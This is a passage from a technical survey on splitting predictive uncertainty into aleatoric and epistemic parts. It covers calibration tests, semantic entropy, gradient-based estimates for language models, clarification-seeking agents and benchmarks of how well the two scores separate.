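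Hoarau also states the test in terms of variance. Draw values of p from the second-order prediction and measure their average squared distance from the observed share of positive labels. This distance has to equal the variance of the prediction. But for any prediction with mean m and an observed share r,

average squared distance = variance + (r − m)².

The variance appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels, so the test only checks whether r equals m. If every group has 50 patients who need casts, the model passes even if it reports A for the clear-cut scans and B for the ambiguous ones. Epistemic calibration can therefore detect a wrong mean that ordinary calibration misses, but it can't show that the reported spread is right.

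In Hoarau's experiments on CIFAR-10, split into ten yes-or-no tasks, networks that used dropout or a similar method did well, while random forests did worst among the ensemble and Bayesian methods. Bayesian logistic regression was nearly perfect on simulated data that fitted its assumptions but poor on the images. These results help compare the methods' mean predictions within groups, but they don't show which method best separates chance from ignorance.

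### Repeated measurements and joint predictions

Pair prediction also works for numerical outcomes. In *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?*, Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues (2025) prove that, for a calibrated model, the covariance of two predicted measurements equals the variance of the true means over all the inputs the model can't tell apart. They intend this for laboratory sciences, where repeating a measurement is routine.

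Suppose a sensor in a wind tunnel reads 40 on average at one setting and 50 at another, with noise variances of 9 and 25. The settings are equally common, and the model's input doesn't include the setting. A single reading has a variance of 42, of which 17 comes from noise and 25 from the unknown setting. Two readings at the same unknown setting have independent noise but the same mean, so their covariance is 25.

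The second reading for each input must be a separate measurement. Foglia and colleagues show that if a single reading is used twice, the covariance is the total variance, 42 in this example, because both copies contain the same noise.

Joint prediction has a similar name but concerns outcomes for different inputs. According to Johnson and colleagues, Ian Osband and colleagues argued in 2021 that we should judge a model by the probability it gives to a whole list of outcomes for many inputs, and Zheng Wen and colleagues gave theoretical reasons why such predictions help with decisions. The hospital with ten patients and eight beds needs such a prediction. A pair model does not describe how one patient's result is related to another's.

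Osband's group designed a network called an epinet to make joint predictions, but trained it on one label per input. Its spread is therefore reliable only if the group's assumptions about the data are correct. In the first CIFAR-10H test, its predicted variance was 0.015, but its actual squared error was 0.071.

### When repeated labels are missing or dependent

Many outcomes happen only once. Two doctors can read the same scan, but a patient's fracture can't heal twice under the same conditions. Ahdritz and colleagues consider this limit inherent in the problem. Without repeated labels, telling ambiguous scans from a mixture of clear-cut ones requires assumptions, for instance in a prior.

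Even when an input has several labels, they only measure what the labelers believe. If every doctor overlooks the same hairline fracture, p is 0 and the labels agree perfectly. The model can then be both calibrated to those labels and certain of its prediction while the fracture goes untreated.

The labels also have to be independent draws for each scan. Suppose doctors are evenly split on every scan, but the second doctor copies the first one's note a fifth of the time. Both then call for a cast on 30% of scans instead of 25%, so the covariance is 0.05. A pair model would classify a fifth of the variance as epistemic, although all of it is aleatoric. A small panel can cause the opposite error. If a clinic has two doctors who always disagree about ambiguous scans, the covariance for those scans is −0.25, but a variance can't be negative. Drawing labels at random from a large pool of annotators,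 as in CIFAR-10H, makes both problems less likely. It also requires more work, and Ahdritz and colleagues leave open how to divide a labelling budget between more labels per input and more inputs.

The guarantees are averages over cases with the same prediction. For a particular patient, as Johnson and colleagues acknowledge, p either lies in the interval or doesn't. A model could even give every scan the same second-order prediction and be perfectly higher-order calibrated, if it reported the spread of p over all scans. That spread may also change when the clinic starts seeing different patients.

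### Frequencies and beliefs

These methods measure how often each value of p occurs in a group of cases. Those frequencies are a reasonable belief about one scan if the doctor knows only which group the scan belongs to. For example, if half the scans in the group clearly show a fracture and half clearly show none, the doctor should hold belief B about the next one.

This is compatible with the impossibility result of Bengs and colleagues, which concerns losses that compare a second-order prediction with a single label. Each scan has only one p, but p varies across a group of scans, and several labels per scan make it possible to estimate that variation. But the expected loss on k labels depends only on the first k moments of the belief, so there is still no fixed number of labels that can make a loss strictly proper for every possible second-order prediction.

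Repeated labels also don't capture ignorance that comes from having too little data. Suppose a coin has landed heads 3 times in 10 tosses. All the tosses share one probability of heads, p, so a second-order calibrated model would have to report the true p with a variance of 0, which nobody can do reliably after ten tosses. A Bayesian who started from a uniform prior reports a standard deviation of 0.13. This isn't second-order calibrated, but it better reflects what ten tosses can show. A pair model fitted to five scans has a similar problem. If the doctors agree about all five, the best-fitting prediction rules out disagreement and doesn't reflect how few scans it is based on.

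A Bayesian prediction can be higher-order calibrated if the prior matches how p varies from case to case. Suppose a mint produces coins whose true p is uniform between 0 and 1, and we toss each coin ten times. Among the coins that land heads 3 times, the true values of p follow Beta(4, 8), which is the Bayesian's posterior. Here the uniform prior is a claim about the mint's coins, which we can test by tossing many of them repeatedly. Someone with only one coin can state the same prior, but it describes only what they believed before the first toss.

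## Splitting the uncertainty of language models that are already trained

Most of the methods so far need control over a model's training, or at least repeated labels. People who use a large language model usually have neither. Such a model is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. It answers a question by drawing one token after another from its predicted probabilities, so it can give a different answer each time someone asks.

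A model's answers to the same question can vary because many answers are right, or because the model hasn't learned the right one. Suppose a model is asked ten times to name a city in France, and it answers "Paris" five times, "Lyon" three times and "Marseille" twice. It is then asked ten times who won France's 1931 presidential election, and it answers "Doumer" five times, "Briand" three times and "Lebrun" twice. All three cities are correct, but only Doumer won the election. The shares are 50%, 30% and 20% for both questions, so they don't show whether the model lacks knowledge.

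The entropy split can't separate the two kinds of uncertainty in a trained language model, because its epistemic score measures disagreement between candidate models. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a deployed language model is a single set of parameters. Treating that single set as the posterior gives an epistemic score of 0 and counts all the uncertainty as aleatoric, including what comes from missing knowledge. The two kinds call for different actions, since an ambiguous request is a reason to ask the user what they meant, while a missing fact is a reason to look it up or leave the answer to someone else.

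### Semantic entropy

Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues used it in 2024 to detect hallucinations, which are fluent but false answers. It takes a question as input and returns one number:

1. Ask the model the same question many times.
2. Use a second model to check which answers imply each other, and group those answers together.
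3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group and calculate the entropy of the groups.

The grouping keeps differences in wording from affecting the entropy. Suppose the five correct answers about the election were "Doumer" twice, "Paul Doumer" twice and "It was Doumer" once. Counting these as three different answers gives an entropy of 2.25 bits, while grouping them gives 1.49 bits.

The question about French cities also scores 1.49 bits. Semantic entropy therefore measures the total uncertainty in the model's answers and doesn't split it. If a question has only one right answer, there is no aleatoric uncertainty, so the total is all epistemic. Most tests of the method have used such questions.

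*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) explains mathematically why entropy indicates epistemic uncertainty when a question has one right answer. It defines epistemic uncertainty as the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the model's answer probabilities from the true ones. With one right answer, this is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that answer. When entropy is high, no answer has a high probability, including the right one, so epistemic uncertainty must be large.

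Low entropy guarantees less, because a model can be confident and wrong, but a low average loss limits how often that happens. Suppose the average loss is 0.5 bits, and the model gives some answer a probability of at least 90% on 80% of questions. If that answer is wrong, the right one has a probability of at most 10%, so the loss is at least 3.3 bits. Such errors can therefore occur on at most 15% of all questions, or 19% of the confident ones.

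There can still be many confident errors, which semantic entropy can't detect. A model that answers "Briand" every time has an entropy of 0. The position paper *Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* argues that most current methods share this defect, because they measure how much a model's answers agree, not whether they are correct.

### Comparing clearer versions of a question

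Some questions have several answers because the user left something out. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) give the example "When did the first Harry Potter movie come out?", whose answer depends on the country. They cite a finding that 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, are ambiguous.

Bairu Hou and colleagues proposed a method for such questions in 2024. A language model first rewrites the question in several clearer versions, such as "in Britain" and "in Japan". The model then answers each version several times, and the results go into the formula

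total entropy = disagreement between versions + average entropy within versions.

This is the entropy split with versions of the question in place of candidate models, but with the labels swapped. Disagreement between versions counts as aleatoric because it comes from the question, and the entropy that remains within each version counts as epistemic.

Suppose the model always gives one date for Britain and another for Japan. Averaging its answers gives each date a probability of one half, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it from disagreement between the versions of the question. If the model instead gives each date half the time whichever country the question names, the total is still 1 bit, but all of it is uncertainty within the versions. In the first case the model should ask the user which country they mean, and in the second it should search for the date.

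The method can count a model's ignorance as ambiguity in the question. Suppose the film opened on the same day in both countries, but the model confidently invents a different date for each. The formula then attributes the whole bit to the question, even though the user didn't need to specify a country. A possible remedy is to measure ambiguity from the interpretations instead of the answers, as the title of *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) suggests.

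Clarification can also mislabel variety among correct answers as epistemic uncertainty. "Name a city in France" is already clear, so careful rewriting leaves the same mixture of cities in the answers to every version, and the method labels all 1.49 bits as epistemic. Tomov and colleagues make the general objection that clarification doesn't address questions that have several right answers however precisely they are phrased. Clarification also requires many extra answers per question. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) calls for a more efficient method that could respond fast enough for medical questions.

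### Testing whether a suggested answer changes the model's own

In 2024, Yadkori and colleagues designed a method for questions with several right answers. It places an answer in the prompt, asks the question again and measures how much the model's probabilities change. They reasoned that a wrong suggestion is less likely to sway a model that has learned the facts.

For example, the model may give "Lyon" a probability of 30% and keep it near 30% after the prompt mentions Lyon as a possible answer. If mentioning Briand in the prompt raises his probability from 30% to 70%, the model probably had little information about the election. Pair prediction makes a similar comparison, but it trains the model to treat the first answer as an expert's.

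Without that training, a model may repeat the suggested "Lyon" because text often repeats itself, or avoid it because people who list cities don't usually name one twice. Either change would look like ignorance about France. Tomov and colleagues also consider the method's assumptions unrealistic, citing research on how language models respond when a prompt contradicts what they have learned.

### Probes on internal activations

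A language model's activations are the numbers it calculates internally while processing a text. A probe is a small model trained to predict something from them. Tomov and colleagues recorded the activations at the last token of each question, before the model began to answer. They trained probes, some linear and others small neural networks, to predict the error in the model's answer probabilities, using questions for which they had an estimate of that error. A trained probe can then predict the error for a new question from the activations alone.

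A probe could in principle succeed where methods based on answers can't, because the activations might differ between a well-known set of cities and a half-remembered election even if the probabilities are the same. Experiments would be needed to find out whether they do.

### Tests on questions with several right answers

Tomov and colleagues prove that no method can find a model's error from its answer probabilities alone. For any set of probabilities, the error is 0 if the true probabilities are the same, but at least log K if the only right answer is the one the model considers least likely, where K is the number of possible answers. For example, suppose a model that reports only its mean prediction gives each of two answers about a scan 50%. Its error is 0 if the scan is truly ambiguous and 1 bit if the scan clearly supports one answer.

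To test estimators in practice, they needed questions with known answer probabilities. They took two existing question sets, MAQA and AmbigQA, and counted how often passages in the English Wikipedia supported each right answer. For "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?", they found 188 passages for Elsa and 91 for Anna, so they set the true probabilities at 67% and 33%. This gave them 468 questions from MAQA and 2,553 from AmbigQA. For comparison, they used TriviaQA, where each question has one right answer.

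The experiment covered three families of open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5), each in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions. The score is the probability that the estimator gives the higher value to whichever of two questions has the larger error. Random guessing would score 0.5. The table shows the range of scores across the six models. The ensemble combines the three model families and uses their mutual information.

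| Estimator | TriviaQA | AmbigQA | MAQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.57–0.67 | 0.52–0.59 |
| Suggested answers | 0.69–0.90 | 0.56–0.66 | 0.53–0.60 |
| Linear probe | 0.65–0.75 | 0.56–0.59 | 0.57–0.65 |
| Neural-network probe | 0.69–0.80 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Ensemble | 0.85–0.87 | 0.58–0.60 | 0.50–0.51 |

All the estimators are much less useful when questions have several right answers. "Near chance" accurately describes their performance on MAQA but slightly understates it on AmbigQA, where many questions turned out to have almost no ambiguity. On the most ambiguous questions, several estimators gave higher uncertainty scores when the errors were smaller. The suggested-answer method did no better than semantic entropy, although it was designed with such questions in mind.

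The contrast was sharper in larger models. From the smallest version of Gemma 3 to the largest, the score for semantic entropy rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA and fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA. Tomov and colleagues suggest that small models often haven't learned any of the right answers, so their answers vary widely and the variation is still a sign of missing knowledge. A larger model's answers are more likely to vary because several are right. If this trend continues, semantic entropy will be even less informative about questions with several right answers in the much larger models that most people use.

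The weakest part of the study is its definition of truth, which is based on how often Wikipedia mentions each answer. A model that always answers "Elsa" names a princess correctly every time, but its error is about 1.3 bits because the "true" share for Anna is 33%. A model that answers a single-answer question correctly only about 40% of the time has the same error. For someone who just wants the name of a princess, these are very different failures. On most questions, models trained to follow instructions repeated one answer even when several were right. Part of their "epistemic uncertainty" is therefore a mismatch with Wikipedia's frequencies.

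Tomov and colleagues got similar results with counts from two other large collections of text, but they concede that nobody has shown that a language model would approach such frequencies with unlimited data. The proof doesn't depend on the counts, so it supports the general conclusion more firmly than the exact scores do.

One of their arguments against ensembles is weaker than it seems. When each member is certain of a different answer, mutual information is at its highest, but the average of the members may happen to match the truth, and they then count the epistemic uncertainty as 0. Someone with belief B about a scan that is really ambiguous also has the right mean but is still ignorant of p, and that person's error is small by luck. Over many questions, luck should average out. If the members' predictions were distributed like the true probabilities, mutual information would equal the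 average error, so the ensemble's score of 0.5 on MAQA is a real failure.

The study recommends training models to represent uncertainty, for example through evidential methods or training on joint distributions. Evidential methods that learn from single labels would not solve the problem, because no loss on single labels is minimized only by a faithful second-order prediction.

### Estimating epistemic uncertainty from gradients

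Grünefeld and colleagues use the sensitivity of a prediction to the model's parameters, which is information that the answers don't contain. If a small change in the parameters would change the prediction a lot, other models that fit the training data about as well might make a different prediction.

The method starts from the variance split, in which epistemic uncertainty is the variance of p over the posterior. Near the trained parameters, p changes roughly in a straight line, with a slope for each parameter. The list of slopes is the gradient, g. The variance of p is then approximately

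gᵀ Σ g,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the parameters, which describes how uncertain they are and how their errors are related. Nobody can calculate Σ for a large language model without its training data. Grünefeld and colleagues therefore assume that all parameters are equally uncertain and independent. The estimate becomes the sum of the squared slopes, up to an unknown constant.

For example, in the logistic regression from the section on priors, every patient has a predicted probability of 50% when α = β = 0. The slope of that probability is ¼ with respect to α and x/4 with respect to β. The squared slopes add up to 1/16 for a patient with x = 0 and 5/16 for a patient with x = 2, so the second prediction gets five times the epistemic score of the first.

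The procedure takes a question and the model's answer. It averages the probabilities of the answer's tokens and calculates the gradient of that average in one backward pass, the operation that training uses to adjust parameters. The epistemic score is the sum of the squared entries of the gradient. The aleatoric score is the average of p(1 − p) over the tokens, where p is a token's probability. In one timing test, the procedure was 46 to 107 times as fast as methods that need the model to answer repeatedly.

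Assuming equal uncertainty is crude, but estimating Σ from other text makes a model seem too certain about the topics that text covers. Grünefeld and colleagues demonstrated this with a small model that sorts newsgroup posts by topic. The ranking under equal uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the ranking from the full training data, compared with 0.92 to 0.96 for estimates from single groups of topics. On small artificial classification problems, the epistemic score had a rank correlation of between 0.44 and 0.99 with the nearly exact variance from MCMC.

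They then tested whether the scores could tell correct answers from incorrect ones in four language models. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions. "P(True)" is the probability the model assigns to its own answer being correct. A score of 0.5 again means chance performance.

| Method | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.55 | 0.54 |
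| Aleatoric score | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Epistemic score | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Both scores combined | 0.61 | 0.63 |

The epistemic score contributed something on TruthfulQA but almost nothing on TriviaQA. Grünefeld and colleagues conclude that factual errors can occur without disagreement between plausible parameters, so epistemic uncertainty may be less useful for detecting hallucinations than people had assumed. They also warn that results vary too much between models to support decisions about individual answers. The comparison with semantic entropy needs some caution because Tomov and colleagues got at least 0.73 for it on TriviaQA, with other models and a slightly different target, so 0.55 may understate its performance.

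The two scores are also not a true split. Under the method's own assumptions, p is the mean prediction, so p(1 − p) is the total uncertainty in the variance split, not the aleatoric part. For belief B, the method would give an aleatoric score of 0.25, but the correct value is 0. The error is small only if the epistemic variance is small. The epistemic score also has an unknown scale, so we can't tell what share of the uncertainty it represents.

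Assuming equal uncertainty also ignores how much data lies behind each parameter. In the clinic with 990 scans of wrists and 10 of ankles, a model could have one parameter for each group. If it predicts 50% for both, the two gradients are equally large, so the scores are the same, although the posterior variance should be about a hundred times as large for ankles. Grünefeld and colleagues argue that equal uncertainty is a better approximation for very large networks, because data constrain only a small part of them. Their checks against a reference posterior stop at about 100 million parameters, while the language models they used have billions.

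### Do conversations need a different split?

Kirchhof and colleagues doubt that two categories are enough for language-model agents, which can hold a conversation, search for information or use software. They first show that researchers disagree about what the categories mean. For example, belief B has the maximum epistemic uncertainty if the term means disagreement between candidate models, but almost none if it means the number of candidates that remain.

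Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that whether uncertainty is called aleatoric or epistemic depends on the modeller's choice, as Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen had said about engineering. Their main argument is that an agent can ask follow-up questions. Suppose a user asks about the Harry Potter film without naming a country. Given only the conversation so far, the uncertainty is aleatoric because it can't be reduced. But it is also epistemic, because the agent can reduce it by asking which country the user means. It might become aleatoric once the agent stops asking, then epistemic again if the agent thinks of another question.

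They propose three lines of research instead:

- **Underspecification.** An agent should recognise when a user has left out information or hasn't made the task clear. More training can't remove this uncertainty, because the missing information is in the user's head. In one study they cite, the best model, a version of GPT-3.5, identified ambiguous questions with 57% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.
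- **Interactive learning.** An agent should choose follow-up questions that the user can answer, and stop before the user loses patience.
- **Richer answers.** An agent should explain which possibilities remain, why it can't decide between them and what would settle the matter.

They also give three objections to their own position. The old terms are still useful during training, especially for choosing which examples to label. An agent might learn when to ask questions just by imitating customer service records. And when one system passes its uncertainty to another, a number is easier to use than an explanation.

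A stronger reply is that the film question is like the X-ray with no side view, because the user's answer would be an additional input. An agent can calculate the value of that answer without labelling the uncertainty aleatoric or epistemic. So the example shows that the labels are incomplete without a list of inputs, which is a less serious problem than incoherence.

But Kirchhof and colleagues are right that two totals don't tell an agent what to do, because it needs to know whether the user, a search engine or nobody can supply the missing information. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, by Oh, Park and colleagues, also argues that research should move from single questions to interactive agents.

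### Asking models to state their uncertainty

Users of a commercial model often can't see its token probabilities, let alone its gradients, but they can ask it how uncertain it is. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) tested a version of Kirchhof and colleagues' first proposal this way on five models, including GPT-5.1.

At each step, the prompt required the agent to give two numbers between 0 and 1. "Request uncertainty" was how much the user had left unspecified, and "action confidence" was how likely the next action was to help. If request uncertainty reached 0.5, the agent had to ask for clarification. Matsnev compared this prompt with two that required only confidence, one of which kept the earlier confidence statements in view.

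The tasks came from a simulated online shop and a simulated household. In half of them, Matsnev removed details such as the colour of a shirt or where to put a mug. An agent that asked for clarification on one of these tasks received the full instructions. The main measure was F1, which is high only if an agent asks about most of the vague tasks and few of the clear ones.

The separate number helped. On the household tasks, the new prompt's average F1 was 73% higher than the simpler confidence prompt's and 36% higher than the other prompt's. In the shop, it had the highest F1 for all five models.

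The absolute scores are much less impressive. An agent that asked for clarification on every task would have an F1 of 0.67, because half the tasks are vague. With the new prompt, agents averaged 0.68 on household tasks and 0.46 on shopping tasks. Agents did distinguish vague household tasks from clear ones, with an average accuracy of 68%, but their accuracy on shopping tasks was 49%, no better than chance. GPT-5.1 asked about only a tenth of the vague shopping requests. Part of this failure could come from how the test defines vagueness, since it may be reasonable to buy a shirt without asking when the user hasn't named a colour.

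The stated confidence was also too high. GPT-5.1's stated confidence exceeded its actual success rate with every prompt and on every set of tasks, by an average of 24 to 66 percentage points. Success rates fell slightly as the prompts asked for more, from 28.6% to 27.0%. Matsnev attributes this to the extra work of assessing uncertainty, though a difference that small could be due to chance.

Neither number shows how firm a probability is. A test of firmness could use Jaynes's idea that a firm probability hardly moves when new evidence arrives. Suppose a model gives a coin a 50% chance of landing heads, along with a statement of how firm that figure is. The tester then adds that the first toss landed heads. If the model's statement was that the coin is known to be fair, its probability of heads on the next toss should stay at 50%. If the statement was that nothing is known about the coin,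 in the sense of belief C, the probability should rise to two thirds. If the probability changed by the same amount in both cases, the model's statements about firmness would carry no information about how it uses evidence.

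## Whether the components measure separate sources

Anyone who acts on the aleatoric and epistemic scores separately assumes that each one measures its own source of uncertainty. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an image classifier. If a photograph clearly shows an object that the classifier hasn't learned, the epistemic score should be high, and a person could probably name the object. If something hides the object, the aleatoric score should be high, and taking another photograph may help but asking a person won't. If the scores mix the two sources, a user can't tell whether to ask a person or take another photograph.

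The axioms for the formulas concern what the scores should be for a given belief. Experiments have tested whether the scores of trained networks behave as their names suggest, and the results are mostly discouraging.

### Nineteen methods on ImageNet

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) ran the broadest test in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*. They reimplemented nineteen methods and compared them on thirteen tasks, using CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Twelve of the methods produce a second-order prediction, including deep ensembles, dropout, the Laplace approximation and two kinds of evidential network. The other seven produce a single uncertainty score, such as the entropy of an ordinary network's prediction. On ImageNet, they started all the methods from the same pretrained network and left out one of the single-score methods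 because it was unstable and needed too much memory.

Mucsányi and colleagues used the entropy split to calculate an aleatoric and an epistemic score for every test image with each of the twelve second-order methods, then compared how the two scores ranked the images. A rank correlation of 1 means the orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlations ranged from 0.78 to 0.99 on ImageNet and were at least 0.88 for eleven of the twelve methods on CIFAR-10. A second family of formulas gave similar results. An image with a high aleatoric score almost always had a high epistemic score too.

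No method was best at everything, as the table of ImageNet results shows.

| Task | Best method | How it compared |
|---|---|---|
| Spot images with added blur, noise and similar damage | Mahalanobis | Its lead vanished when the damage was slightly worse than in its training |
| Match the disagreement among human annotators | Evidential networks | Nearly all methods had rank correlations of 0.37 to 0.46 |
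| Predict which answers are wrong | Evidential networks | Their lead vanished when classifiers had to be similarly accurate |
| Decline to answer the most uncertain cases | Deep ensemble | Few methods beat an ordinary network |
| Give calibrated probabilities | Laplace approximation | It used extra data to adjust its probabilities |

The Mahalanobis method measures how far an image's internal representation is from those of the training images. It was the best at spotting damaged images, the benchmark's test of epistemic uncertainty, and its scores were almost unrelated to annotators' disagreement. A "shallow" ensemble, whose members share most of one network, was the best second-order method at spotting damaged images, but only when its predictions were summarized by something other than mutual information, the epistemic score of the entropy split. With mutual information, it did no better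 than an ordinary network.

Mucsányi and colleagues conclude that one should define the task first and then choose an estimator for it. In their experiments, the rankings of methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet differed substantially on nine of the thirteen tasks, so a method's success on small images is weak evidence that it will work elsewhere.

### How much correlation is too much?

A high correlation between the scores doesn't prove that they fail to measure separate sources. As de Jong and colleagues point out, the two kinds of uncertainty may occur together, and accurate scores would then have to be correlated.

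The X-ray example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose ten doctors label every scan, and an exact Bayesian starts from belief C each time. If all ten agree, the aleatoric score is 0.36 bits and the epistemic score is 0.051 bits. If they split evenly, the scores are 0.94 and 0.058. Both scores rise as the labels become more evenly split, so their rank correlation is exactly 1, even though the Bayesian has made no mistake. Every scan has the same number of labels, so the epistemic scores hardly differ, but rank correlation ignores the size of the differences.

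Mucsányi and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. Some correlation is unavoidable because ImageNet has fewer examples of ambiguous images. To estimate how much, they correlated the models' epistemic scores with the annotators' disagreement and got at most 0.45, well below 0.78. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between the Mahalanobis score and an ordinary network's entropy, which they took as a sign that separate estimators are possible.

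Neither figure settles whether the components measure separate sources. The annotators' labels measure ambiguity only roughly, with many ties, and even the scores chosen because they matched those labels best seldom had a correlation above 0.46 with them. A correlation of 0.45 is therefore about as high as these labels allow, and can't serve as a ceiling for the correlation between two computed scores. The 0.15 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a random number would have a correlation of 0 with anything. An ordinary network's entropy measures total uncertainty, even if the network's designers use it only as an aleatoric score.

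A better argument comes from another experiment in the benchmark, in which Mucsányi and colleagues added epistemic uncertainty to the data. This should have separated the scores, but the correlations between them hardly fell.

### Changing the data and the noise separately

Rather than comparing the scores with each other, a tester can change one source of uncertainty and see which score moves. de Jong and colleagues did this with two experiments:

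1. They trained models on between 1% and 100% of the data. The epistemic score should fall as the data increase, and the average aleatoric score should stay the same.
2. They randomly changed between 0% and 100% of the training labels. The aleatoric score should rise with the noise, and the epistemic score should stay roughly the same.

The first experiment's expectation that the aleatoric score stays constant as the data grow is correct on average for a Bayesian with the right prior. Individual scores may rise or fall, but the changes cancel out over many scans. In the example with ten doctors, the aleatoric scores range from 0.36 to 0.94 bits, and their average is 0.72, the same as before any doctor had looked. The average epistemic score falls from 0.28 to 0.06. So if a network's average aleatoric score drifts as the data grow, its prior or its approximation is at fault.

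The expectation about the epistemic score in the second experiment is more doubtful. Noise makes probabilities harder to estimate, and Wimmer and colleagues expected the epistemic score to rise somewhat in a similar test. How much it should rise depends on the formula. When ten doctors split evenly instead of agreeing, the epistemic variance rises from 0.006 to 0.019, while the mutual information barely changes. The entropy split therefore has an advantage in this experiment that is unrelated to the quality of the model.

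De Jong and colleagues ran both experiments on two image datasets, a table of wine measurements and recordings of brain activity, with four approximate Bayesian methods. Each score generally changed with its own source of uncertainty, but it also changed with the other. The aleatoric score rose as the amount of data increased, whereas Wimmer and colleagues had mostly seen it fall. The length of training may explain the difference. De Jong and colleagues trained for more passes through the data when there were fewer examples, so that the models would fit them, and a network trained many times on a few examples tends to become too confident about them. If so, the aleatoric score partly reflects how long the network was trained.

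The best result came from a deep ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the error rate as the experimenters changed one source of uncertainty at a time.

| Score | Amount of data changes | Label noise changes |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic (mutual information) | 0.97, should be 1 | 0.02, should be 0 |
| Aleatoric (average entropy) | 0.95, should be 0 | 1.00, should be 1 |

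Of the epistemic and aleatoric scores, only the epistemic score passes. The choice of formula matters here too, since the epistemic score's correlation with label noise was 0.69 when it was computed with the expected pairwise divergence instead of mutual information.

Pretraining made the separation much worse. When de Jong and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of an ImageNet-pretrained network on CIFAR-10, the epistemic scores were tiny and both unwanted correlations were at least 0.9. This may explain part of the disagreement with Mucsányi and colleagues, who used pretrained networks on ImageNet. It is also a problem for users, who normally start from a pretrained network.

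Correlation doesn't measure how much a score changes, so a score that barely changes can still have a correlation of 1 with the error rate. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) instead divides the percentage rise in the epistemic score by the percentage rise in the aleatoric score as label noise grows. If noise raises the aleatoric score by 50% and the epistemic score by 5%, the ratio is 0.1.

Ordinary image datasets contain almost no aleatoric uncertainty, so testers add noise by hand, according to *From Risk to Uncertainty* (2024), which swaps the labels of chosen pairs of classes. Aleatoric scores can reflect only part of even such obvious noise. Wimmer and colleagues randomly assigned three quarters of the labels in a four-class problem. The label entropy was then at least 1.88 bits out of a possible 2, but the aleatoric score of a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, remained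 moderate.

### Beliefs that a small ensemble cannot express

Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) show in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* that an ensemble with a fixed number of members cannot produce some pairs of aleatoric and epistemic scores, whatever its members predict.

Suppose the right belief about a scan is that it is clear-cut, with a 95% chance of showing a sound bone and a 5% chance of showing a fracture. The mean predicted chance of a fracture is 5%, and the total uncertainty is 0.29 bits, all of it epistemic. An ensemble of twenty networks can express this belief if nineteen predict a 0% chance of a fracture and one predicts 100%. The closest an ensemble of two can get with the same mean is one network at 0% and the other at 10%, and the second network's prediction has some entropy of its own. The table shows the highest possible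 epistemic score for each size of ensemble.

| Networks | Predictions | Aleatoric score | Epistemic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | one at 0, one at 10% | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| 5 | four at 0, one at 25% | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| 10 | nine at 0, one at 50% | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 20 | nineteen at 0, one at 100% | 0 | 0.29 |

With five networks and two labels, the aleatoric score must be larger than the epistemic score whenever the mean prediction is below about 7% or above about 93%. The uncertainty in a confident prediction will therefore look mainly aleatoric, even if it comes from ignorance.

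The impossible pairs all have an aleatoric score below 1/N bits, where N is the number of networks, so a larger ensemble has fewer of them. Christensen and colleagues prove where the boundary lies for two labels and conjecture it for more, and their simulations support the conjecture. They say the two scores shouldn't be read as independent when the aleatoric score is below 1/N bits.

This can't be the whole explanation for the correlations on ImageNet. An evidential network outputs a full distribution, so it has no limit of this kind, yet its scores were just as entangled. Its problem is more likely the one that Shen and colleagues identified. If training gives every familiar image about the same number of pseudocounts, S, the variance split for two labels is

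- aleatoric = m(1 − m) × S/(S + 1)
- epistemic = m(1 − m) × 1/(S + 1)

where m is the mean prediction. The epistemic score is then just the aleatoric score divided by S, and contains no separate information.

### Disagreement shrinks as networks grow

An ensemble's epistemic score can also fall without any gain in knowledge. Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) found in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* that the epistemic uncertainty of Bayesian networks becomes very small as the networks get larger, even with little training data. They report that this harms the detection of unfamiliar inputs, and leave its causes to later work.

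In 2025, Andreas Kirsch suggested that a large network may behave like an ensemble of smaller ones, averaging away their disagreements internally. Suppose small networks trained on the same scans disagree completely, half predicting 0 and half predicting 1, so that an ensemble of them represents belief B. If a large network works like the average of sixteen randomly chosen small ones, its prediction will usually be near 50%, and the variance between large networks will be a sixteenth of the variance between small ones. An ensemble of large networks therefore comes close to belief A. The epistemic share of the variance falls from 100% to about 6%, even though the training data are the same.

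Kirsch's experiments with ensembles of ensembles and with wider networks fit this account. The account is still a hypothesis about what happens inside large networks, since nobody can directly count the small networks inside a large one.

Christensen and colleagues saw the same trend when they trained networks with between 4 million and 41 million parameters. The epistemic share of total uncertainty fell to about 20% in the largest network. They think their boundary contributes to the fall, because larger networks make more confident predictions, and the epistemic score can't be high for those. Adding members to the ensemble raised the epistemic share.

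In their experiments, however, the larger networks were better at detecting unfamiliar images. Their lower scores did not prevent this because detection depends only on how the scores rank the images. The aleatoric score often detected unfamiliar images better than the epistemic score did, which is the opposite of what we would expect if only the epistemic score responded to unfamiliar inputs.

### A straight line that reports its misfit as noise

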